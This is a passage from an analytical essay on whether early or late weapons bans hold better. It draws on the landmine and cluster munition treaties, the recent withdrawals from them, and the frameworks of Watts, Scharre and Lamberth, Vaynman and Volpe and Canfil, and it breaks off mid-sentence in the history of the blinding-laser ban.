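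Visible harm doesn't always lead to a norm. The treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect 75 years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no state that owns the weapons has joined it. Shells and bombs kill civilians in almost every war fought in cities. Campaigners raised the problem at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2016 but made no progress, and Ireland later led talks on a political declaration, which is weaker than a treaty. So the view needs an explanation of why suffering leads to a norm in some cases and not others.

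### How a norm spreads

The best-known account is the norm life cycle of Finnemore and Sikkink, which has three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

A norm emerges through the work of norm entrepreneurs, people with strong ideas about proper conduct who set out to convert governments. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the ICRC and to press for a treaty under which armies would treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Such people need an organisation that can get them a hearing with officials and the press. They can't force a powerful state to agree, so they rely on sympathy as well as facts. They also have to displace existing beliefs, as when Dunant's colleagues had to persuade commanders who regarded captured doctors as spoils of war. States must usually write the norm into specific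 rules before it can spread, because the rules define violations and help governments coordinate their disapproval.

The cascade begins at a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have joined. Some states are critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them, others because of their moral standing. After the tipping point the motive changes, and governments join to fit in, to look legitimate, and because their leaders care what others think of them. Women's suffrage spread this way. Campaigners needed more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to win over twenty states, and until then no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from a movement at home. About 48 more countries followed in the next twenty years, including some with no such movement.

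A norm is fully internalised when people stop arguing about it. Hardly anyone now debates whether medics should be protected in war, for example. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many norms never get that far.

An acknowledged weakness of the model is that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. A threshold that scholars find only afterwards describes the change but does not explain it. The model also does not require victims, because norm entrepreneurs can create an issue by naming and dramatising it, as the ICRC did for blinding lasers before any army had used one. The view that norms follow harm therefore adds its own claim, that persuasion is far easier when the suffering is already visible.

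### Decades of mines, and little evidence

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or touches it, and it can go on killing long after the war is over. Armies have used such mines since the American Civil War and laid them in great numbers in the Second World War. Yet the Geneva Conventions of 1949 dealt only with who should clear mines already in the ground.

Erickson's *Changing History?* describes the first diplomatic talks on landmines. In 1973 experts convened by the ICRC concluded that some uses of anti-personnel mines had indiscriminate effects, and they called for talks on restricting or even prohibiting them. At meetings in 1974 and 1976 governments disagreed over whether the mines were indiscriminate by nature or whether a self-destruct mechanism would solve the problem. The major powers blamed guerrillas and careless use by poorer armies. In 1977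 governments agreed on two new protocols to the Geneva Conventions that restricted no particular weapon. The CCW followed in 1980 with a protocol that limited where armies could lay mines, but it had many loopholes and few members.

Armies had been maiming civilians with mines for decades before the 1990s, so harm alone can't explain why governments acted then and not in the 1970s. Erickson points to evidence of the scale of the problem, which arrived only in the 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and as Western aid organisations reached the parts of Southeast Asia where the United States had fought. In the 1990s campaigners and officials commonly cited an estimate of about 26,000 people killed or injured by mines each year. The figure was rough because nobody was counting systematically, but governments had no better one to dispute it with.

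Six humanitarian organisations that worked in mined countries founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. None came from the traditional disarmament movement. They put survivors on camera, recruited celebrities and found retired officers to testify that the mines were unreliable and of little strategic value. They also tied the ban to existing law, arguing that mines already broke rules states had accepted because they harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately.

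In a 1998 study of the campaign, Richard Price, who coined the term grafting, explained why these methods worked. Armies had never had to justify the anti-personnel mine, because it was an ordinary piece of equipment. Campaigners shifted the burden of proof by publicly asking each government why it needed the mines. Officials then had to show that the military benefit outweighed the injuries, and many couldn't do so convincingly. Those with an answer, such as the Americans on South Korea, had to ask for an exception. This kind of questioning depends on a long record of use, because an army can't be asked to prove from experience that it needs a weapon it has never fired.

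Erickson herself gives more weight to the end of the Cold War. While it lasted, the superpowers concentrated on nuclear arms control and their allies largely went along. After the Soviet Union collapsed, nobody knew which threats would matter next or who would lead, so smaller states and private organisations had room to set their own agenda. This is also an argument about timing, but it depends on changes in world politics rather than on the weapon. One case can't separate the two explanations, because the political opening came within a few years of the evidence about mines. The failures of the 1970s do show that a shocking weapon isn't enough to produce a norm if the big powers control the agenda.

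### Leaving the consensus forum

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single government can block a proposal. When the 1996 review conference failed to agree on a total ban, Canada invited the governments that wanted one to meet outside the UN. It worked with a core group of eight small states, the ICBL and the ICRC. Opponents could observe the talks but not block them. Russia and the United States sent observers, and China stayed away.

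The United States preferred to negotiate at the UN's Conference on Disarmament, where it had more control over the outcome. It also wanted exceptions for its security needs. The organisers refused because they valued a strict text more than an American signature.

Support then grew much as the life cycle predicts. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the world's total, backed a ban. France and Britain, which both made mines, joined them in mid-1997, and South Africa under Nelson Mandela brought moral authority, especially among African states. Governments adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa on 3 December. The treaty, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, came into force in March 1999, less than seven years after the campaign began.

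In the CCW, which works by consensus, reluctant powers can weaken a text until it barely restricts them, but they do join it. The Ottawa negotiations, held among willing states, produced a complete ban without the states whose mines mattered most. According to Euronews (2025), the states outside the treaty include China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, the two Koreas and the United States. Several of these are critical states by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, since a ban can't end the use of mines without them. The organisers were relying on stigma to restrain the states that stayed out.

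### What the ban changed

The change among members was large. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the ICBL and its sister coalition on cluster munitions, the treaty had 166 members by late 2025, and 94 of them had destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Greece and Ukraine had missed their destruction deadlines by more than fifteen years. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. The survey now lists 12 countries that still make them or have not renounced the right to, none of them members. In its assessment, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are actively producing or developing them.

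Countries outside the treaty have behaved very differently from one another. Erickson, writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, found that many of the strongest military powers had generally complied with a treaty they refused to join. The United States is the clearest example. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it made no new mines, used mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country for mine clearance. It had stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, and exported none until it sent some to Ukraine in late 2024. By contrast, Myanmar's army has laid mines in every year since the survey began in 1999, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Armed groups also laid mines in ten member states between mid-2024 and October 2025, and Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying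 them along their border, which Cambodia denied.

Casualty figures are the most quoted measure of the ban's success, but they need careful interpretation. The ICBL's researchers recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013, a real improvement even if early records were patchy. The trend has since reversed. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, about 19 a day, up 10% on 2024 and the most since 2020. At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026).

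These totals include unexploded shells and home-made devices as well as factory-made mines, and they reflect old wars as much as new breaches. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, lists Myanmar first, with 1,891 casualties, and Syria second, with 1,602. Neither has joined the treaty. Syria's figure rose by more than half because civilians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government, often to uncleared land. More worrying for the norm is that casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, the highest since 2011.

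By the three tests, the ban did very well on adoption and well on restraint among its members. Outside the membership, restraint held mainly in states that were not fighting on or near their own territory. Many armies had also stopped caring much about the weapon when the treaty was made. Erickson thinks the low strategic value of mines is one reason the big powers didn't try harder to block the treaty. If she is right, visible harm led to a ban partly because the ban's opponents had little reason to defend the weapon.

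### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and kill people later, much as mines do. Public anger over cluster munitions dates from the 1970s, as it does for mines, and the campaign against them closely copied the Ottawa method. CCW members failed to agree to open negotiations in 2006, so Norway invited willing governments to separate talks in 2007, and those governments adopted a treaty in 2008.

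The repetition shows that the landmine ban was not a fluke of one weapon or one group of campaigners, but the campaigners had to concede more the second time. Erickson attributes this to the large military powers, which had regained much of their influence over what counted as a security problem after the attacks of September 2001 and used it to weaken new agreements. The compromise was in the treaty's definition of the weapon, which exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each can find a single target and disable itself should it fail. This brought back, in a limited form, the technical fix that governments had debated for mines in the 1970s and that campaigners had defeated in 1997.

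Russia, China and the United States stayed out of the cluster munitions ban, as they had the landmine ban. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine from 2023. In December 2026, the British mine-clearing charity MAG (2026) cited an increase of almost 240% in recorded cluster munition casualties.

### The withdrawals

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, arguing that it needed every available means to deter Russia. Twelve days later, its defence minister and those of Estonia, Latvia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty too. They wrote that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed in April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military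 threat but wanted to prepare in case the threat changed.

| State | Joined the landmine treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

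Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated they will make mines again. In October 2026 Al Jazeera reported that Finland was seeking a million of them, according to a headline in Dominican Republic Post's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026).

In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and it doesn't let a country leave while it is fighting. Researchers report growing signs that Ukraine has laid mines, though they can't tell how many. The other members rejected the suspension at their annual meeting in December 2025. They expressed "regret" over the five departures, and New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. The UN Secretary-General, the ICRC and at least 22 member states had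 already protested, but ICBL-CMC described the reaction as relatively muted.

The departures coincided with a change in American policy. Abramson reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the restrictive 2022 policy on 2 December 2025. His memo allows American forces to use mines anywhere in the world and lets commanders decide when to lay "non-persistent" ones.

### Is a late norm a weak norm?

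Supporters of early rules could read the withdrawals as proof of their case. States banned a weapon that their armies had used for generations, and when danger returned, some of them chose to allow it again. If nobody had ever fielded mines, there would have been no practice to go back to. The ban's lateness may have made the return easier, since commanders knew how to fight with mines and engineers knew how to make them. Finland had also kept more than 12,000 for training, as the treaty permits.

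But lateness doesn't explain why these particular states left. All five border Russia or its exclave of Kaliningrad, and they acted after Russia had invaded a neighbour and mined large parts of it. They haven't tried to leave the 1993 convention on chemical weapons, which states also made after the weapons had been widely used. If lateness itself made norms weak, these states should be turning against that convention too. Many of the states that never joined the landmine treaty also faced an enemy across a land border from the start, including the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Armenia and Azerbaijan. The five joined in quieter years, but their situation now resembles that of the states that stayed out.

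Even so, a threatening neighbour isn't enough by itself to make a state leave. Norway also borders Russia, and it has stayed in the treaty and criticised the departures. The armies of the departing states weren't pressing for mines either. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces reviewed the treaty and advised against leaving. Their commander said more modern weapons could do the job better, mines didn't work well against armoured units, and guarding minefields around the clock would take too many people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was currently no need to withdraw, and Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they didn't regard mines as a critical capability. All three governments decided to leave within a few years of these judgments, Estonia's within about three months. The politicians may have wanted to show resolve to Moscow and their own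 voters as much as they wanted the weapon.

In these statements the officers defended the treaty by arguing that mines were inefficient, not that using them would be wrong. On Finnemore and Sikkink's account, that is how people talk about a norm they have adopted without internalising it. The dates of joining fit this account too. All five governments ratified or acceded between four and thirteen years after the treaty came into force, in the part of the cascade when governments join largely to conform. A government that joined for that reason has less reason to stay when its neighbours and allies change their minds. Late joining may therefore be a better sign of a weak norm than late rule-making, although five cases from one region aren't enough to establish this.

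The treaty's exit rule probably hastened the departures. A member may leave on six months' notice, but not if it is at war when the notice runs out. The drafters meant to keep the ban in force when it mattered most, but the clause gives a country that fears invasion a reason to leave early. If it waits for the attack, the treaty will not let it withdraw during the war, as is the case for Ukraine.

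Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* argues that when one side systematically breaks the rules, others gradually become less willing to accept the disadvantages of keeping them. If this alone explained the departures, they should have spread to other members that had watched the same war. But by November 2026, no sixth state had left, Lebanon had joined, and the treaty had 162 members.

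## The view that the weapon decides and timing only seems to

People who disagree about timing tend to cite either blinding lasers, which states banned before any army had used them in battle, or anti-personnel mines, which states banned after armies had laid them for more than a century. But many armies could do without either weapon, and that may matter more than when states banned them. Erickson thinks mines had little strategic value by 1997, and armies that renounced blinding lasers could keep other lasers for use against sensors.

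Some scholars think states generally give up weapons they hardly need and keep those they rely on, whether a ban is proposed early or late. On this view, timing only seems to matter, because the weapons proposed for early bans differ from those proposed for late ones.

### Six traits of a weapon

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the law professor and US Army reserve lawyer Watts (2015) surveyed rules on weapons from the medieval crossbow to the nuclear bomb. He identified six traits that help explain why states accept limits on some weapons and resist them on others.

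Watts puts effectiveness first and divides it into access, the power to reach enemies who were out of reach, and dominance, the power to win a battle or a war. Burning liquid gives access because it gets into bunkers that bullets can't. It causes dreadful injuries, yet in 1980 the CCW's members only limited the use of incendiary weapons near civilians, and armies may still use them on soldiers. Gas also gets into bunkers, but it is expensive, acts slowly and can blow back on the troops who release it. Watts suspects that states banned gas as much for these faults as for its cruelty. His example of dominance is the nuclear bomb, whose owners have accepted no specific law-of-war rule on its use.

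States are more willing to ban a weapon if ordinary medical care can't deal with the wounds it causes. Surgeons use X-rays to find metal fragments, but they have to do exploratory surgery to find fragments that X-rays can't show. CCW members agreed by consensus to ban weapons designed to leave such fragments. Bullets and shell splinters are much more common, but military hospitals know how to treat the wounds they cause, and states have rarely restricted either.

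By contrast, powerful people are keen to restrict disruptive weapons and nearly always fail. A church council banned the crossbow in the twelfth century, mainly to protect mounted nobles, according to Watts, but archers went on using it. Efforts to ban submarines, which threatened Britain's supremacy at sea, failed several times. Notoriety can help a ban take hold where a weapon's other traits don't, as when campaigners made landmines notorious enough to overcome decades of military habit.

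Watts's two remaining traits, novelty and deployment, are really about timing. He finds mixed effects for novelty, since states accepted early limits on gas and bombing from the air but resisted them on nuclear weapons and submarines. He draws on the historian O'Connell, who thinks officers accept a new weapon more easily when it descends from a familiar one, as the missile does from the catapult shot. Watts also finds that states have been somewhat more willing to restrict weapons they have not yet fielded. But he calls the connection tenuous, because governments are unlikely to build a weapon that plainly breaks the law. A weapon may therefore be both unfielded and easy to ban because nobody wanted it.

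Watts drew the traits from the cases they are supposed to explain, and he has no rule for weighing one against another. Poison is disruptive, for example, so states should have resisted a ban, yet they have long accepted one. He answers that poison disrupted politics, through assassination, more than it disrupted battles. That may be right, but six traits with exceptions can explain almost any outcome after the fact. He also concedes that politics, timing and personalities can outweigh anything about the weapon.

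### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offer a simpler scheme in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They ask whether states want a limit (desirability) and whether states could keep to it (feasibility). They build on Watts and on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who also thinks a uniquely useful weapon is the hardest to ban.

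Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel wounds, indiscriminate effects and the danger of destabilizing a crisis or a political order. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with nuclear and chemical weapons. States have denounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective politically.

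Desirability also depends on reciprocity, since a state has more reason to hold back if its enemy will do the same. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

Feasibility has four parts:

- **Clarity.** A flat ban such as "no gas" gives enemies an obvious line to observe. The cluster munitions treaty has a simple slogan and a complicated definition, which Australia helped to shape so that it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank munitions.
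- **Ability to comply.** The law required submarines to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. German captains tried this early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships.
- **Ability to verify.** Some treaties provide for inspectors, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked several of their nuclear agreements with their own intelligence services.
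- **Number of states.** During the Cold War an agreement often needed only two governments.

An accident can also make a rule impossible to keep. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's populated areas. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

None of the four conditions requires a rule to come early or late. But Lamberth and Scharre give timing a small role, since they think it may be easier to ban a weapon before armies rely on it for defence. They also warn that early drafters often wrongly predict how a weapon will develop.

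### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, some much closer than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that how close they are affects whether states can check compliance with an agreement without giving away other secrets. They measure how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration).

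When outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, a state can cheat without hiding the activity, so its rivals need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. When a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon also sees many other things. Inspecting shipyards to count battleships, for instance, could expose secrets about other military and commercial ships. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era, and the results largely fit their theory.

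| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian goods** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to checking an agreement | Warships and aircraft: inspection exposes too much, but outside observation can often replace it |
| **Hard to tell from civilian goods** | Nuclear technology: checking needs intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: checking needs intrusive inspections, which states can't tolerate |

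They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone", and agreements failed to emerge for almost every technology in it. They set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology, and they don't claim that technology decides the outcome. Their theory is about whether states can design an agreement they can verify, so it applies less to unwritten norms or to treaties with little inspection, such as the ban on landmines.

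A technology's place in the table can also change. Vaynman and Volpe base distinguishability partly on physical form and the time a factory needs to switch to military production, and both can change as a technology matures. Aircraft seem to be an example. In the speech *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, Ford (2021), a former American arms control official, describes how negotiators at the League of Nations tried to limit air power in 1926 and 1927. They argued over whether to count engine horsepower, lifting capacity or personnel, and how to treat civilian aircraft that a government could convert for war. The talks failed. By 1991, however, European states were able to agree on limits on combat aircraft, partly because a fighter jet no longer looked much like an airliner.

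If aircraft became easier to distinguish with time, waiting helped. But a technology can also spread into more civilian industries as it matures, in which case waiting makes inspection harder. The theory therefore allows timing to matter, but it doesn't imply that one stage is best for every weapon.

### Sorting the record by stage

In an appendix, Scharre and Lamberth list 44 historical attempts at arms control and judge the success of each. Sorting them by stage gives a rough test of whether early rules do better.

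The table excludes four entries: three ancient Indian prohibitions whose success is unknown, and the general Hague rule against weapons that cause superfluous injury, which covers no particular weapon. Each of the other 40 is dated by its earliest rule. Its stage depends on whether armies had used the weapon in combat by that date or, where a treaty keeps weapons out of a place, whether anyone had already put them there. "Held" covers Scharre and Lamberth's verdicts of successful, largely successful and generally successful. Verdicts such as "short lived", "mixed success" and "collapsed" go in the middle column.

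| Stage | Held | Held in part or for a time | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use (14) | **9:** weapons in Antarctica (1959); weapons of mass destruction in space (1967); weapons on the moon (1967); nuclear-free zones (1967); nuclear weapons on the seabed (1971); anti-satellite weapons (1970s, unwritten); neutron bombs (1970s, unwritten); fragments X-rays can't detect (1980); blinding lasers (1995) | **3:** explosives from balloons (1899); missile defences (1972); intermediate-range missiles (1987) | **2:** gas projectiles (1899); bombing undefended cities (1907) |
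| Early use (11) | **7:** poisoned bullets (1675); expanding bullets (1899); nuclear tests (1963); spread of nuclear weapons (1970); numbers of nuclear weapons (1972); biological weapons (1972); environmental modification (1976) | **1:** exploding bullets (1868) | **3:** crossbows (1097); attempted submarine bans (1899); limits on submarine use (1907) |
| After wide use (15) | **8:** firearms in Japan (1607); poison (1899); sawback bayonets (First World War, unwritten); chemical and bacteriological weapons (1925); exports for chemical and biological weapons (1985); chemical weapons (1993); landmines (1997); cluster munitions (2008) | **6:** civilian firearms in England (1523); size of navies (1922); incendiary weapons (1980); missile exports (1987); conventional forces in Europe (1991); conventional arms exports (1996) | **1:** landmines (1980) |

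By this count, 64% of the rules made before use held, as did 64% of those made during early use and 53% of those made after wide use. The difference is small, and other reasonable codings change how the three groups rank.

| Way of counting | Before use | Early use | After wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coding | 9 of 14 (64%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Partial and temporary successes count as held | 12 of 14 (86%) | 8 of 11 (73%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
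| Without the five bans on weapons in particular places | 4 of 9 (44%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Dated by fielding, not combat | 8 of 11 (73%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| Mines, cluster munitions and nuclear numbers reduced to partial successes | 9 of 14 (64%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

The five bans on weapons in particular places have the biggest effect on how the early rules rank. States promised to keep weapons off the moon and out of Antarctica when hardly anyone had a use for weapons there. Without these five bans, the early rules drop from joint best to worst, as people who think the weapon decides would expect.

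Nuclear weapons are also hard to assign to a stage. Only one state has used them in war, and only in 1945, so judged by combat use they are still at the early stage. But they were already widely fielded when most of the treaties appeared. Counting by fielding therefore moves the three nuclear entries and the intermediate-range missiles to the late stage. It also moves missile defences and anti-satellite weapons to early use.

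The last row updates Scharre and Lamberth's 2022 verdicts. They already described the restraint produced by the mine and cluster munitions treaties as mixed. Since then five states have left the mine treaty, Lithuania has left the cluster munitions treaty and New START has expired.

Several smaller choices are also debatable. Submarines count as early use because a Confederate crew sank a Union warship with one in 1864, although no navy depended on them until much later. If the Austrian balloons of 1849 count as bombing from the air, two of the early rules that did badly move out of the first row. Scharre and Lamberth treat the bans on biological weapons and environmental modification as pre-emptive, although Japan had already used biological weapons and the United States had seeded clouds over Indochina.

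The list also contains very few proposals that governments rejected. If states turn down early proposals more often than late ones, the table makes acting early look more promising than it is. Forty entries, some of which overlap, can't settle the question, but they do show that some rules have failed at every stage.

### Why leading states rarely agree early

Early rules may be rare because of what states know about each other. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), the political scientist Justin Canfil asks why arms control mostly concerns weapons that at least one side already has. The usual explanation is Collingridge's, that people can't foresee the harm, but Canfil thinks it is incomplete.

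He points to secrecy. A state that leads in a new technology hides its work to keep others from copying it, and its rivals do the same, so the leader can't tell how close they are. It believes its lead is comfortable and sees no reason to give it up. By the time it learns that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already deployed, and the leader is caught in a competition it can't win. Early control appeals only to an unusually far-sighted leader that suspects its lead will be short.

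The leader's beliefs can determine whether it accepts a ban. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than Canfil's, that a lasting lead is worth 10 points to a state, being overtaken is worth minus 10, and a ban is worth zero. A state that puts its chance of keeping the lead at 80% expects to gain 6 points by competing (8 minus 2), so it refuses a ban. If it learned that its real chance was 30%, it would expect to lose 4 points (3 minus 7) and would prefer the ban, even though the weapon was the same.

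Canfil makes his argument with a formal model in which states learn about one another as they compete. He supports it with original data on anticipatory agreements since 1850 and with two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems.

His article *Can they control the weather?* (2024) describes the weather case. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. In 1971 Nixon's officials thought rainmaking was nearly ready for military use and expected to be able to use hurricanes as weapons by the end of the decade. By late 1972 American intelligence believed that the Soviet Union was probably ahead. The CIA estimated that the Soviet programme was six times larger and was behind only in hurricane modification, by five to seven years.

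American officials chose to agree with Moscow to leave a poorly understood technology alone rather than spend far more on it. States have been joining the resulting treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention, since 1977. The United States made sure the treaty left room for rainmaking and fog control, which the country already did well. The treaty bans only hostile uses with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and *Geoengineering and Security in the Indo-Pacific* points out that a state can therefore defend its work by claiming peaceful intent.

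The case supports Canfil's account, because the Americans wanted a ban after they learned they had lost their lead. It also fits the view that the weapon decides, because they kept the methods they found useful and gave up ones they might never have mastered. Public pressure is a rival explanation, since newspapers exposed the cloud seeding between 1971 and 1974 and the defence secretary had to apologise for misleading Congress. Canfil replies that the White House at first responded to the controversy by seeking a tenfold increase in research funding.

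His other case is deep-sea launch systems, which states also restricted early. In 1971 they agreed to keep nuclear weapons and their launch installations off the seabed.

But knowing more about a rival doesn't always lead to restraint. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* describes a model in which states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply to win when they learn they are close. In this model, openness usually lowers the risk but can raise it when winning is very decisive. So discovering a close rival might lead to a treaty, as it did with weather modification, or to a more reckless race.

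### How selection can look like an effect of timing

If Canfil is right, early agreements mostly concern technologies whose leader doubts that it can stay ahead. Campaigners may skew the sample further by choosing early targets that armies will not try hard to keep. The result would be a selection effect, a misleading pattern that arises because the cases compared were different from the start.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the apparent effect of timing could be. Suppose that bans on weak weapons hold 80% of the time and bans on strong weapons 20% of the time, whatever the timing. Suppose also that 90 of 100 early bans concern weak weapons, but only 20 of 100 late bans do. Early bans would then hold 74% of the time and late bans 32%, even though timing has no effect.

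| | 100 early bans | 100 late bans |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on weak weapons | 90, of which 72 hold | 20, of which 16 hold |
| Bans on strong weapons | 10, of which 2 hold | 80, of which 16 hold |
| Total that hold | 74 | 32 |

Timing has no effect in this example. Early bans on weak weapons succeed as often as late ones, and the same is true of strong weapons. In the totals, acting early appears to more than double the chance of success, but the whole gap of 42 bans comes from the kinds of weapon that states tried to ban at each stage.

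Comparing totals can also make early rules look less useful than they are. A government that still values a widely used weapon can refuse a late ban, so the late bans that exist may mostly concern weapons whose owners had lost interest. That could explain why 14 of the 15 late entries in Scharre and Lamberth's list held at least partly or for a time.

The obvious remedy is to compare weapons of similar military value that states tried to regulate at different times. Scholars would have to measure each weapon's value without looking at whether its ban held. It would be circular to call gas useless because armies gave it up and then say armies gave it up because it was useless.

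### Who decides what a weapon is worth

The main reply to the view that the weapon itself decides whether a norm takes hold is that governments act on their own judgement of a weapon's value, which is often wrong. Before the First World War nobody knew how much gas would help an army, and Germany tried it in the hope of breaking the deadlock. In 1971 Nixon's officials expected hurricane weapons within a decade, but Canfil describes today's weather control as extremely primitive. Governments can also misjudge a weapon's harm. States condemned expanding bullets as inhumane in 1899, but many police forces now prefer them because they are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander.

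Judgements also change over time. Watts notes that a weapon that can reach previously safe enemies has the most influence until someone fields a defence against it. A weapon also loses value when its owner finds a substitute. Erickson finds that powerful states have accepted some bans because their technology let them work around the new rules, and have weakened agreements where it didn't. Mines have regained value, much more because governments' fear of invasion grew than because the weapon changed. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that many governments probably thought they were giving up a weapon they no longer used. But Finland and Ukraine were already hinting at withdrawal from the mine ban in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea.

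A rule can even help to keep a weapon weak. Canfil thinks weather control may be so primitive partly because of the 1977 treaty. If he is right, the ban looks easy today because it came early enough to discourage the research that might have made the weapon valuable. People who classify weapons by their present usefulness would then attribute the ban's success to the weapon's weakness, when it was partly due to timing.

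Political change can affect agreements on many weapons at once. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Most of the weapons involved changed little between the two decades, so their properties can't explain the drop.

Weapons that states tried to regulate twice offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the rule against gas failed after 1899 but largely restrained armies in battle after 1925. The limits on landmines failed after 1980, but the 1997 ban was generally successful. The rules on how submarines could attack merchant ships broke down during the First World War, and the renewed rules of the 1930s broke down during the Second. Submarines best support the view that the weapon decides, because navies valued them throughout. Gas is harder to reconcile with that view, because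 the weapon stayed much the same while armies learned from using it that it would not win a war.

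## Did the ban on blinding lasers hold because it came early?

Armies learned from using gas that it would not win a war. They had no comparable experience of blinding lasers, which were still mostly prototypes when states banned them. The ban has had much less trouble than those on gas and landmines, but that could be because it came early or because armies hardly wanted the weapon.

### From science fiction to a sales leaflet

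The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny point on the retina, making the beam about 100,000 times as intense, so even a low-energy laser can blind. Doctors cannot reverse the damage, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995).

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The campaign that succeeded began in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few interested states objected and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference merely asked governments to take care when they developed new weapons. Sweden raised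 the subject at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

To establish the facts, the ICRC then held four meetings of laser specialists, eye doctors, psychiatrists, lawyers and officials between 1989 and 1991. Participants at one meeting compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. By the last meeting most participants wanted a new protocol to the CCW, though they disagreed over whether existing law already forbade blinding. Governments were harder to persuade, as many officials agreed that war should spare civilians but could not see why the law should limit the harm done to soldiers in combat.

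The campaign got its chance in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly to strengthen its rules on mines. Sweden pressed until the agenda left room for a new protocol. In September 1994 the ICRC published its pamphlet comparing lasers with gas. The cover showed soldiers blinded in the First World War, and the eight pages inside explained how lasers blind, why soldiers could not protect themselves and how sudden blindness leads to severe depression. The pamphlet ended with an appeal to act before large numbers of people were blinded. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and American blinded veterans joined the campaign. By January 1995, 25 states had spoken in favor of a protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all. But the review conference was likely to work by consensus, so American opposition could have been enough to block the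 protocol.

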